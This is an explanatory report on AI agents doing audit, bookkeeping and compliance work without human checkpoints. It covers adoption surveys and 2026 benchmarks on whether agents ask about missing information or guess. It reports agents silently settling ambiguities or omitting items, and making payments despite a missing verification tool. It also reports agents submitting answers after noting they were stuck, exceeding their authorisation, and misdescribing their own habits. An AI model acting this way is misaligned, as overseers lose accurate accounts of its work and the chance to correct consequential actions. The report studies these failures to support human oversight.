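# AI agents without human checkpoints in audit, finance and compliance: unflagged assumptions and the limits of human review

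## What does it mean for an AI agent to do regulated work without a human checkpoint?

An AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps without a person instructing it at each one. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, code and commands. Companies, banks and accountancy firms now use agents for work that several people used to handle, such as matching bank statements to the accounts or sifting alerts about suspicious payments. A checkpoint is a point in the work where the agent must stop until a person approves what it has done, corrects it or answers its question. Without one, the agent goes from the instruction to the finished result on its own, and a person who reviews the result afterwards can often see little of how the agent produced it.

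Most of this work is bookkeeping, audit or compliance. Bookkeeping means recording a business's transactions and keeping those records consistent with bank statements, invoices and contracts. In an audit, an independent accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of serious error. In compliance, a bank's monitoring software flags a customer or payment, for example as possible money laundering. Someone then gathers the facts and either closes the alert or passes it on for investigation.

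### An agent closes the books

At the end of each month, a company's accountants "close the books". They check that the ledger, the master record of the accounts, contains every transaction, correct any errors and finalize the month's figures. An accountant might ask a chatbot how to treat a prepaid insurance premium. The chatbot answers the question, and the accountant makes any change to the ledger. An agent can instead be given the whole task of closing the books for June. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes a ready-made agent that runs the close checklist, prepares journal entries (the individual postings to the ledger) and produces the reports.

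In a hypothetical small company, an agent prepares the June accounts. It plans which accounts to reconcile and which entries to make, then opens the ledger, the June bank statement and a folder of invoices. The ledger shows £310,400 in the bank, but the statement shows £312,900. The agent traces the difference to a £2,500 supplier payment that the company recorded on 30 June and the bank had not yet cleared, and marks the account as reconciled. One invoice is for an annual insurance premium of £24,000, paid on 1 June. One month of cover belongs to June, so the agent posts £2,000 as an expense and £22,000 as a prepayment, an asset that the company will use up over the next eleven months. It confirms that total debits equal total credits and writes a report stating the month's profit.

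That last check is weaker than it looks. If the agent had charged the whole £24,000 to June, debits and credits would still have agreed, but June's profit would have been £22,000 too low. Checking that totals match can catch an entry with one side missing or mistyped, but not a wrong judgement, and a good part of any close depends on judgement.

A company could make the agent stop at several places along this route:

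| Checkpoint | What the person does there | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| After the plan | Confirms the list of accounts and the period | The chance to correct a misunderstood goal before hours of work rest on it |
| At an unmatched item | Explains it or decides how to treat it | Knowledge that is in nobody's files, such as a dispute with a supplier |
| Before posting | Approves or rejects each journal entry | The last look before the ledger changes; afterwards someone must first find the error, then reverse it |
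| Before a payment | Authorises the transfer | The power to stop money that may be hard to get back |
| Before the report goes out | Reads the whole and accepts it | Examination by a responsible person before managers, lenders or auditors rely on the figures |

Finance chiefs differ on how much they would let AI do without human approval. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Kenneth Paqvalén of the accounting software company Aptitude distinguished between asking AI to analyse data, to recommend something, to prepare a journal entry for a person's approval, and to act autonomously. Paqvalén wanted people to approve AI-prepared entries before any company considers giving AI more autonomy. Irina Berkon of Metallicus, which builds blockchain infrastructure for financial institutions, would let an agent prepare or initiate a payment request, but would not treat that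 permission as authority to approve and execute the payment. Berkon also doubted that a second agent makes an adequate checker, since two agents with the same permissions or vulnerabilities are not really independent. These are practitioners' opinions, some from people whose companies sell the technology, but they follow an old accounting rule that whoever prepares a transaction should not also approve it.

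Suppliers tend to leave the checkpoint to the customer. CFOtech US reported that users of Anthropic's finance agents remain responsible for reviewing and approving output before it reaches clients or anyone files or acts on it. But whether the workflow actually stops until that review has happened presumably depends on how each customer sets it up.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person directs, authorises or reviews the agent's actions or outputs while it works. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), counts this among the ways to reduce the risks of AI in audits. With a human on the loop, a person monitors and adjusts the process as a whole instead of checking each item. In the June close, an accountant in the loop would open the insurance entry and approve it. An accountant on the loop would look at how many entries the agent posted,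 how many were later reversed by colleagues and which accounts cause the most trouble, and would then change the agent's rules, without anyone having to look at the insurance entry.

A human in the loop is not always a checkpoint. For example, a person may review entries as the agent posts them, but the agent continues without waiting for a response.

A common compromise is to review exceptions only. The Cyprus Mail, reporting the views of the market research firm IDC, described employees who check only the transactions on which the AI's confidence falls below a set threshold. If the agent handles 5,000 transactions in a month and flags 150, nobody examines the other 4,850. The oversight gap is the difference between the decisions an agent makes and those a responsible person has actually examined. It does little harm if the agent is unsure when it is wrong, but an error made with high confidence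 is recorded without review. IDC nonetheless expects businesses to move gradually towards the human-on-the-loop model, partly because people who check long queues of machine output grow tired and inattentive.

### What is special about regulated work

Regulated work differs from other work that follows the same steps, such as a warehouse stock count, first because a named person must answer for the result. That person, who is often licensed, takes responsibility by signing off the work. For a company's accounts, this usually falls to the finance chief and the directors, and Paqvalén's view was that a wrong number from an AI would still appear over the finance chief's name. For an audit, it falls to the partner in charge, and *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, states that under auditing standards the human auditor is always accountable.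 For British banks, a Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) official told Reuters that the regulator would use its senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

The person who signs also has to be able to show the reasoning. Auditors keep workpapers that record what they did, what evidence they found and what they concluded, in enough detail for another experienced auditor to follow. Without that record, the audit work is deficient even if the conclusion is correct. An agent therefore has to record why it chose one treatment over another, as well as its final entries, and put those reasons where a reviewer will look.

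Auditors tolerate errors below materiality, the size above which an error in financial statements could change a reader's decisions. For a company with £4 million in profit, an auditor might follow a common rule of thumb and set materiality at 5 per cent of profit, or £200,000. One invoice misposted by £1,500 would not matter. But an agent that makes the same mistake on 200 such invoices produces an error of £300,000, and an accountant who samples a handful of them will see consistent bookkeeping.

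Finally, regulators and professional bodies can fine, suspend or strike off an accountant or auditor whose work falls short. In-house bookkeeping often needs no licence, though its figures go into statements that licensed people audit. An agent has no licence to lose, so these penalties fall only on people, who may not have seen the agent's decision.

Agents can still have a role in audits. The consultancy TCS, in *Agents everywhere, adoption somewhere*, treats an audit as a few hundred tasks and assigns each a degree of autonomy. Its main example is journal entry testing, a mandatory search for signs that managers have manipulated the books. Ordinary audit software extracts the entries, and an agent scores every one for warning signs such as round sums or postings at odd hours, where a human team would have to sample. The auditor sets the criteria and decides which flagged entries to investigate,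 and an AI assistant drafts a write-up for the auditor to sign. TCS would let agents run end to end only on recurring, low-risk checks with stable criteria, and would leave materiality, fraud risk and the audit opinion to people. This is a consultancy's proposal, and TCS calls the levels it assigns illustrative, but it shows why asking whether a firm uses agents is too coarse when autonomy can vary by task.

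### How far agents are in use in late 2026

Surveys nevertheless ask mostly the coarse question, and their results vary widely. For finance departments, the most useful figure is IDC's finding that 24 per cent of organisations have AI agents in production in finance, meaning in real work rather than a trial. The Cyprus Mail reported a second IDC figure, that finance respondents have introduced agents into 56 per cent of their processes. This probably includes processes in which organisations have only begun to use agents. IDC's *Agentic AI is accelerating. Execution is lagging*, a summary of a survey of 1,967 leaders in 13 business functions, gives an almost identical number, 56.1 per cent, for the average share of processes in which organisations have started with agentic AI.

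Much of the activity is still piloting. IDC (2026) found in March that 47 per cent of 1,009 enterprises were evaluating or piloting agents. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarised a worldwide survey in which over half of financial services firms were experimenting with agents and around 21 per cent had moved past the pilot stage. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reported on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, in which no more than 12 per cent said their organisations were scaling agents in any one business function.

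According to one much higher figure, 48 per cent of UK financial services executives say their firms use agentic AI. TechRadar's *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an opinion piece by a manager at the automation company UiPath, cites it without a date or sample size. The figure comes from a press release by the accounting firm EY (2025), which surveyed 50 UK executives between March and June 2025, so it represents the answers of about 24 people, given well over a year ago. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. In the same survey, 11 per cent said their firms were using quantum machine learning, a technology barely out of the laboratory, which suggests that some respondents defined use loosely. The figure shows early interest among executives but cannot serve as an adoption rate for 2026.

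Vendors' surveys deserve similar caution. *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reported on a survey of 100 finance chiefs at mid-sized companies, done for Maximor, a technology company. In that survey, 79 per cent said that agents handle at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's 24 per cent. The difference may partly be due to what TCS calls "agentic washing", the relabelling of old scripts and macros as agents.

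Garner Health, an American company that helps employers manage healthcare costs, uses AI heavily in its finance work. It has nearly 750 employees, four of them in accounting and three in financial planning. Its finance chief, Jake Shuster, told The Daily Upside that everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close and the reforecast "is all really being generated through Claude", Anthropic's AI model. Shuster's accountants need to know what good work looks like and turn that knowledge into automated processes. Garner has also advertised for a *Senior Billing & A/R Analyst* to run its AI billing tools and own the controls and review for about 800 invoices a month. On this evidence, people still supervise the AI's work. There are no public figures for how many of Claude's entries a person examines before they reach the ledger, or for the error rate.

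The clearest split between supervised and unattended use comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the detailed questions on agents. Some 80 per cent of those had deployed agents, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported, and the categories overlap:

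- 80 per cent used agents to support decisions
- 46 per cent had agents that execute actions within predefined rules
- 22 per cent had agents that need human approval for certain actions
- 2 per cent had agents that start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement

Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9 per cent of responding firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautioned that the results describe only those firms, not the whole sector.

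The 2 per cent figure probably understates the extent of unattended work. Agents at 46 per cent of these firms post entries "within predefined rules", and may well do so with nobody looking at the individual entry. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found agents at 62 per cent of financial firms, and 93 per cent of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. Definitions may explain much of the difference, since the two surveys' results are not so far apart if autonomy means any action without prior approval.

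Audit firms have moved more slowly. When the FRC published its guidance in March 2026, its executive director Mark Babington said that AI adoption was accelerating and that agentic AI was "expected to follow", according to PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*. TCS's impression is that auditors use AI to draft, summarise and search, and that few engagements use it systematically for risk assessment, testing or weighing evidence.

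## Where does ambiguity arise in this work, and what does it look like when an agent settles it silently?

An instruction such as "close the books for December" leaves out much of what someone needs to know to carry it out, such as which accounting standards apply and which bills belong to December. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) defines hidden assumptions in software specifications as everything that must be true for the specification to be carried out correctly but that it doesn't state. The same definition works for accounting instructions. An experienced accountant fills most of these gaps from memory or by asking a colleague. If an agent fills them by guessing, the finished accounts may not show that it guessed.

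*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification. A request is ambiguous if its words support more than one reading, and underspecified if the words and context together do not settle which action the user wants. "Post the Mercury invoice" is ambiguous at a company with two suppliers called Mercury, but if only one of them has sent an invoice, the context settles which one the user means and the agent can go ahead. A plainly worded request can still be underspecified, such as "pay this invoice" at a company with three bank accounts when nothing indicates which one to use.

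She et al. use provenance, meaning where something came from, to test an action before the agent takes it. The chosen tool must serve some step of the task, so an agent that should request $30 from someone fails if it sends $30 instead. Each factual value must come from the request or from earlier results, so entering $300 instead of $30 also fails. Finally, the action must be better supported than any alternative. An agent told to "handle" a payment request fails this condition if it pays, since the user might just as well have wanted to reject the request. The last condition is the hardest to meet in accounting, because a journal entry can take the correct amount from a genuine invoice and still be unjustified if the same invoice would support a different entry.

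### Four sources of ambiguity

An agent in audit, bookkeeping or compliance can face more than one defensible action for four reasons. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Source | Audit | Bookkeeping | Compliance alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording with several meanings | "Test the large payments": large in dollars, or large for that supplier? | "Clean up the suspense account", which holds unidentified items: trace each item, or write off the balance? | A rule says to escalate "frequent" cash deposits: more than a fixed number, or more than this customer usually makes? |
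| Missing information | The request does not name the accounting standards the company follows | A December bill does not show when the company did the work | The file does not show where the money for a $90,000 transfer came from |
| Contradictory documents | The contract lets the customer return the goods, but a manager's email calls the sale final | The supplier bills for 120 units, but the delivery note shows 100 | The company register names one owner, and the customer's own form names another |
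| Unclear authority | May the agent write to the client's customers to confirm what they owe? | May it pay an overdue bill, or only prepare the payment? | May it close an alert that looks harmless, or only recommend closing it? |

When wording has several meanings, an agent can pick the most likely one. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting every record with a missing value, and doesn't tell the user. That may well be what the user wanted for most data sets, but a suspense account exists to hold unidentified items, and writing them off tidies the ledger without explaining where the money went.

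Missing information is easiest to spot when the software has a required field for it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a payroll agent whose user says "give Sarah a bonus" without giving the amount, the reason or Sarah's surname. The payroll tool needs an employee number and a sum, so the agent must either ask or make something up. There is rarely a required field for the accounting standard a company follows. In an article on Mondaq, audit teams at the accounting firm PKF warned about staff who ask an AI how to account for a transaction without saying whether the company follows international standards or the Canadian ones for private companies. The AI may then give a technically correct answer for the wrong standard, and a junior reader has no reason to doubt it.

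An agent that reads only one of two conflicting documents cannot see the contradiction. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task about a file that was supposed to be the approved 2024 draft of a policy. The file's own details gave 2024 as the version, but the official registry listed 2025. An agent that summarised the file without checking the registry would find nothing wrong with it. Auditors generally trust evidence from outside a company more than evidence from inside it, which settles some conflicts but does not help much when both documents come from the customer.

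Unlike other doubts, doubts about authority can remain even when the facts are clear. A bookkeeping agent can know which bill is overdue, how much the company owes and which account to pay from, and still not know whether it may pay. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the instruction "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit. An agent cannot safely assume it has permission just because the software allows an action, and searching further helps only if the company has written down its limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases in which agents went beyond what their instructions allowed, although neither the user nor the agent meant any harm.

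Many of these gaps appear only after the work has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted 1,131 of them in 300 programming and database tasks. Missing information made up 42 per cent, ambiguous requests 36 per cent and contradictions 22 per cent, but these shares reflect the test's design, not how often each occurs in an office. In the database tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised questions about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description. A company's checkpoint after the plan, before the agent has opened any files, would therefore probably come too early for most of the questions that matter.

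### Five ways to respond

Suppose a company sent a customer a $45,000 bill in December, and the agent cannot tell from the file whether the company delivered the work in December or in January. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, sort agents' responses to missing information into five kinds, which would look like this:

| Response | What the agent does with the bill | Silent resolution? |
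|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | Asks the project manager for the delivery date and posts nothing that depends on it | No |
| Proceeds and asks | Posts the revenue in December and asks for the date at the same time | No |
| Proceeds with a flagged assumption | Posts it in December and states in its report that it assumed December delivery | No |
| Proceeds with an unflagged assumption | Posts it in December as if the date were known | Yes |
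| Omits the item | Leaves the bill out of the accounts without explanation | Yes |

An agent resolves an ambiguity silently when it picks one of several readings that lead to different results, and neither asks about the choice nor records it where a reviewer would see it. This includes leaving an item out without a note to the reviewer. A reader can often tell that a section is missing from a written report, but a missing bill counts as zero in a set of accounts, so leaving it out has the same effect on this year's profit as deciding that it belongs to next year.

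Whether a flag works depends on where and when the agent raises it. A reviewer who reads a two-page report will not see an assumption on line 4,000 of an activity log. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent may rely on a claim only if it has seen evidence that the claim is true, the user has confirmed it, or the agent has disclosed it while the user can still undo the action. Flagging an assumption is therefore enough for a draft journal entry, which an accountant can reverse, but usually not for a payment that has left the bank. In simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues saw two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, make $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing.

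The idea that an agent should hold back when an instruction is ambiguous is older than AI. Zhao and colleagues cite the American Law Institute's 1958 statement of the law on human agents, under which someone who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction is ordinarily not authorised to act on it.

An unflagged guess is worse than a flagged one, even if both turn out wrong. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian observe that when an agent proceeds silently, it leaves no record of what it did not know and gives no one a chance to step in. Users seem to recognise this difficulty. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice.

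Agents have to make many small choices, and a sensible default on a trivial point is not a fault. If an agent files a $14 box of pens under office supplies when it could have used printing costs, no reader of the accounts would decide anything differently. Asking the accountant would take up time worth more than the pens. Trinh and colleagues say that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, so their scoring penalises irrelevant questions. She and colleagues require a source for an email's recipient, but not for text the agent is meant to compose, such as the email's body.

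An agent can also fail by asking too many questions. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 descriptions of agent failures in Reddit posts. In 81 of them the agent had asked for permission or input unnecessarily, and in 276 it had taken a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. These counts do not measure how common either problem is, because people post about what annoys them and cannot report guesses they never noticed.

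A default is trivial only if its total effect is small, and an agent may repeat the same small mistake on hundreds of invoices. A written policy is safer than a default for any decision that recurs. If the company's policy is to expense every purchase under $1,000, the agent doesn't have to guess how to record those purchases.

### Three open items, eight sets of books

A hypothetical company has a profit of $150,000 for the year, with three items still open. It spent $60,000 on a new computer system, which it could either expense this year or spread over three years at $20,000 a year. A $45,000 December bill counts as revenue this year if the company delivered the work in December, and next year if it delivered in January. The company also paid $30,000 to a customer, which is either a reduction in revenue, like a discount, or a marketing cost. Both treatments lower profit by $30,000, so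 the $150,000 already includes the payment and only its place in the accounts is open.

Suppose revenue before the three items is $1,000,000, the system has been in use all year, and tax and the cost of the December work can be ignored. Two choices on each of three items give eight possible sets of books:

| System cost | December bill | Payment to customer | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
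| Expense now | Next year | Reduces revenue | $970,000 | $90,000 |
| Expense now | Next year | Marketing cost | $1,000,000 | $90,000 |
| Spread | Next year | Reduces revenue | $970,000 | $130,000 |
| Spread | Next year | Marketing cost | $1,000,000 | $130,000 |
| Expense now | This year | Reduces revenue | $1,015,000 | $135,000 |
| Expense now | This year | Marketing cost | $1,045,000 | $135,000 |
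| Spread | This year | Reduces revenue | $1,015,000 | $175,000 |
| Spread | This year | Marketing cost | $1,045,000 | $175,000 |

The lowest profit is $150,000 − $60,000 = $90,000, and the highest is $150,000 − $20,000 + $45,000 = $175,000, almost twice as much. A bank might well make a different loan decision depending on which figure the same company reported.

All eight sets of books balance, just as the June accounts would have balanced even if the insurance premium had been wrongly expensed. If the agent spreads the system cost, it records an asset instead of an expense. If it moves the bill to next year, it records deferred income, a liability, instead of revenue. The bank reconciliation also works in every version, because the same cash has moved. An agent could run both checks and correctly report that everything agrees.

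Comparing the result with the expected profit may not help either. Suppose the correct treatment is to spread the system cost and move the bill to next year, which gives a profit of $130,000. An agent that gets both wrong reports $135,000, because charging the whole system cost this year lowers profit by $40,000 and counting the bill this year raises it by $45,000. The $5,000 difference is below a materiality of 5 per cent of profit, or $6,500. Next year's profit is then $25,000 too low, because the $45,000 of revenue and the $20,000 charge for the system are both missing from it.

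The ledger doesn't contain the facts that would settle the three items. For the system, someone has to check the contract to see whether the company controls the software or only rents access to it, which usually makes it an expense. For the bill, the project manager may be the only person who remembers when the team finished. The treatment of the payment depends on whether the customer supplied something separate in return, such as advertising space. If it did not, accountants normally treat the payment as a reduction in the price. The answer may be in a side agreement, or a salesperson may know it but not have written it down.

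A better model would not necessarily do better here. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on what any agent can do without asking. If everything the agent can read would look the same whether the team finished in December or in January, the agent is exactly as likely to post the revenue in December in both cases. More careful reasoning can make it more cautious in general, but cannot make it cautious only when it should be. They advise agents to search when a search can settle the question and to ask when none can. The agent should therefore open the system contract itself and ask the project manager about the delivery date.

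### How the choices accumulate

Three open items would be few for a year-end close. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a 95 per cent chance of choosing the intended reading of each item, and that its mistakes are independent. It would get all three right about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). With 20 items, it would get them all right about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), make exactly one mistake about 38 per cent of the time, and make two or more about 26 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting all 20 right, it would need to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time on each.

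But agents' mistakes do not seem to be independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested this with long sequences of requests to software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 per cent of the segments when it did them one at a time. Multiplying as above predicts that it would complete about 35 per cent of 20-segment sequences, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Some of the gap probably comes from the way the benchmark grades long sequences. The rest seems to arise because a model that handles the early part of a particular system tends to handle the later part too. So 36 per cent may be much too pessimistic as a forecast, though nobody has run the same comparison on ambiguous accounting items.

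Clustering does not make mistakes any rarer. At 95 per cent accuracy per item, an agent makes one mistake in every 20 items on average, whether or not the mistakes cluster. In the extreme case, it would get all 20 items right for 95 companies out of 100, and all 20 wrong for the other five. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It describes the alternative as runs that either go fine or go badly wrong, with no reliable way yet to predict which. In bookkeeping, mistakes could cluster because an agent has misread a policy. If it misunderstands which purchases count as assets, it will make the same mistake with every laptop.

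Later steps also build on earlier ones, so the chance of getting everything right is the chance of getting the first item right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was, and so on. If each correct reading raised the chance for the next item to 98 per cent, the agent would get all 20 right about 65 per cent of the time. A wrong reading can lower the chance for later items. Suppose the agent wrongly records the $60,000 system as an asset in January. It will then post a charge every month, add the cost of a later upgrade to the asset, and include the total in a report to the bank. Each step follows correctly from the one before, so a reviewer who checks any single monthly charge against the list of assets will find that they agree.

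Errors in an agent's own history can also make further errors more likely, even ones that don't follow logically from the first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this "self-conditioning". A manual review of failed runs on three older benchmarks found something similar in about 20 to 48 per cent of the runs, although whether a given step was wrong is partly a matter of opinion.

In principle, a long task also gives the agent more chances to discover an early mistake. The signed delivery note might turn up in a folder it opens later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents on general research and programming tasks. The original fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through, long before the failure became visible. In 72 per cent of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against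 the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Claude annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any runs in which an agent caught its mistake in time.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. If an accountant reverses the agent's December entries and reruns the close without telling it when the team delivered the work, the agent will probably produce much the same books.

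## How often do agents guess instead of asking, and why?

In tests published in 2026, AI agents asked about something missing from their task in 0 to 97 per cent of runs, depending on the model, the kind of task and the software that runs the model. Most of these tests use programming, database, office and research tasks; the next section covers accounting benchmarks. Researchers planted the gaps, so the figures don't measure how often agents meet them in real work.

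### How well agents choose their questions

In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues published HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents ask about the right things. They took 150 software repairs and 150 database queries that strong models could already do, and in each they removed three to five facts or made them vague. In one query, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a second language model that has the missing facts. The colleague gives a fact only if the question is about that specific gap, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

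Trinh and colleagues excluded any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. They also kept only tasks that models solved at most 5 per cent of the time without asking. Guessing therefore rarely works on this benchmark. It works more often in ordinary office work, because the usual treatment is often right.

Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions settle. Ask-F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

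Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks four questions, three of which each settle a different gap. Its precision is 75 per cent and its recall 60 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35, or 67 per cent. If it had asked 50 questions and settled four gaps, its recall would have risen to 80 per cent, but its precision would have fallen to 8 per cent and its Ask-F1 to 14.5 per cent. An ordinary average of precision and recall would have been 44 per cent, a much smaller penalty for the unnecessary questions.

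| Model | Database tasks solved: all facts given | Database tasks solved: must decide whether to ask | Recall (database) | Precision (database) | Ask-F1 (database) | Software tasks solved: all facts given | Software tasks solved: must decide whether to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
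| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks when they were given all the facts, but 5 to 39 per cent when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Each model had three attempts and passed if any of them succeeded, so a company that runs its agent once would see lower success rates.

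The drop is partly because an agent must settle every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61 per cent chance of settling each of four gaps would settle all four in about 14 per cent of attempts (0.61⁴). Given three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36 per cent of the time, close to the 39 per cent that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. The two GPT models solved more than this calculation predicts, perhaps because their questions clustered on certain tasks.

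The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, though the average task had four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but many were too broad to get an answer. In one run, GPT-5.4 had a document stating that a column did not exist in the database, but built its query on that column anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues found this in 45 per cent of one category of its failures, but that category had only 20 runs.

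### Missing rules prompt the fewest questions

A larger comparison, *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in October 2026. It used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (what the agent may and may not do) were either ambiguous or missing. The study tested five models in each of four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls. It ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as a success if the agent finished the intended task and broke none of the task's rules, including rules the agent had not seen.

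| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the rules | Success | Estimated success if someone had answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
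| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. For the last column, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent had asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The estimate is probably generous, since it assumes that one question would have recovered all the missing information.

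When the rules were missing, agents finished as much work as they did with complete instructions, but broke a rule in about 95 per cent of runs. Their success rate was 0 per cent, which is unsurprising because an agent can't knowingly obey a rule it has never seen. They could have asked what they were allowed to do, but must have done so in only roughly 4 or 5 per cent of these runs, since answers would have raised success only to 3.2 per cent. A missing goal usually leaves work visibly unfinished, but a bookkeeping agent not told about a payment limit would pay the bills and look as productive as one that had permission.

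The harness affected how often agents asked questions more than the model did. Averaged over the same five models, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of the incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three harnesses. A company that switches harnesses may therefore unintentionally change how often its agent asks.

### What an answer is worth

In *LHAW* (February 2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues measured what happens when a simulated user does reply. They deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions. They then ran agents on each version and sorted the versions into three groups: those where agents always failed, those where results varied, and those where agents reliably worked out the missing information.

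Working alone, five models solved 39 to 47 per cent of the incomplete versions of 100 tasks that involve a range of software tools. With a user to ask, they solved 21 to 32 percentage points more. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73 per cent, and both gained 32 points. GPT-5.2 also asked more questions in each of those runs, so it interrupted its user much more for the same benefit.

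The same model can behave quite differently on another kind of work. On software repairs, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent and its share of tasks solved rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A finance department cannot safely use an agent's behaviour in one job to predict its behaviour in another.

### Stated assumptions are commoner than questions

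An agent that does not ask can still flag its assumption. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), Wen, Dong and colleagues studied this in research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences from research questions and sorted the agents' responses into three kinds. The table shows the range of results across three sets of questions when all three types of detail were removed.

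| Agent | Asks the user | States an assumption and proceeds | Shows no sign of having noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Reports on the incomplete questions met 26 to 65 per cent fewer of the original requirements than reports on the complete questions, but the sources they cited supported their claims about as often. One complete question was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell by half. A reviewer who checked that report's footnotes would have found little wrong with it.

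In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. If so, the larger loss is not a reason to avoid flagging assumptions.

AgentHabit found a similar pattern in everyday tasks in the second half of 2026. Song and colleagues ran 18 models on 86 tasks, three times each. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated. Fourteen of the models also answered a questionnaire about their usual behaviour. They chose "proceeds with flagged assumptions" in 62 per cent of their answers about missing information, but on average did this in 36 per cent of the cases where information was missing. In 91 per cent of the relevant answers,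 they said they ask the user questions both before and after a first answer, but they did so in 16 per cent of cases. Because an agent's own description of how it handles gaps is unreliable, buyers should watch it work.

### Knowing when to stop

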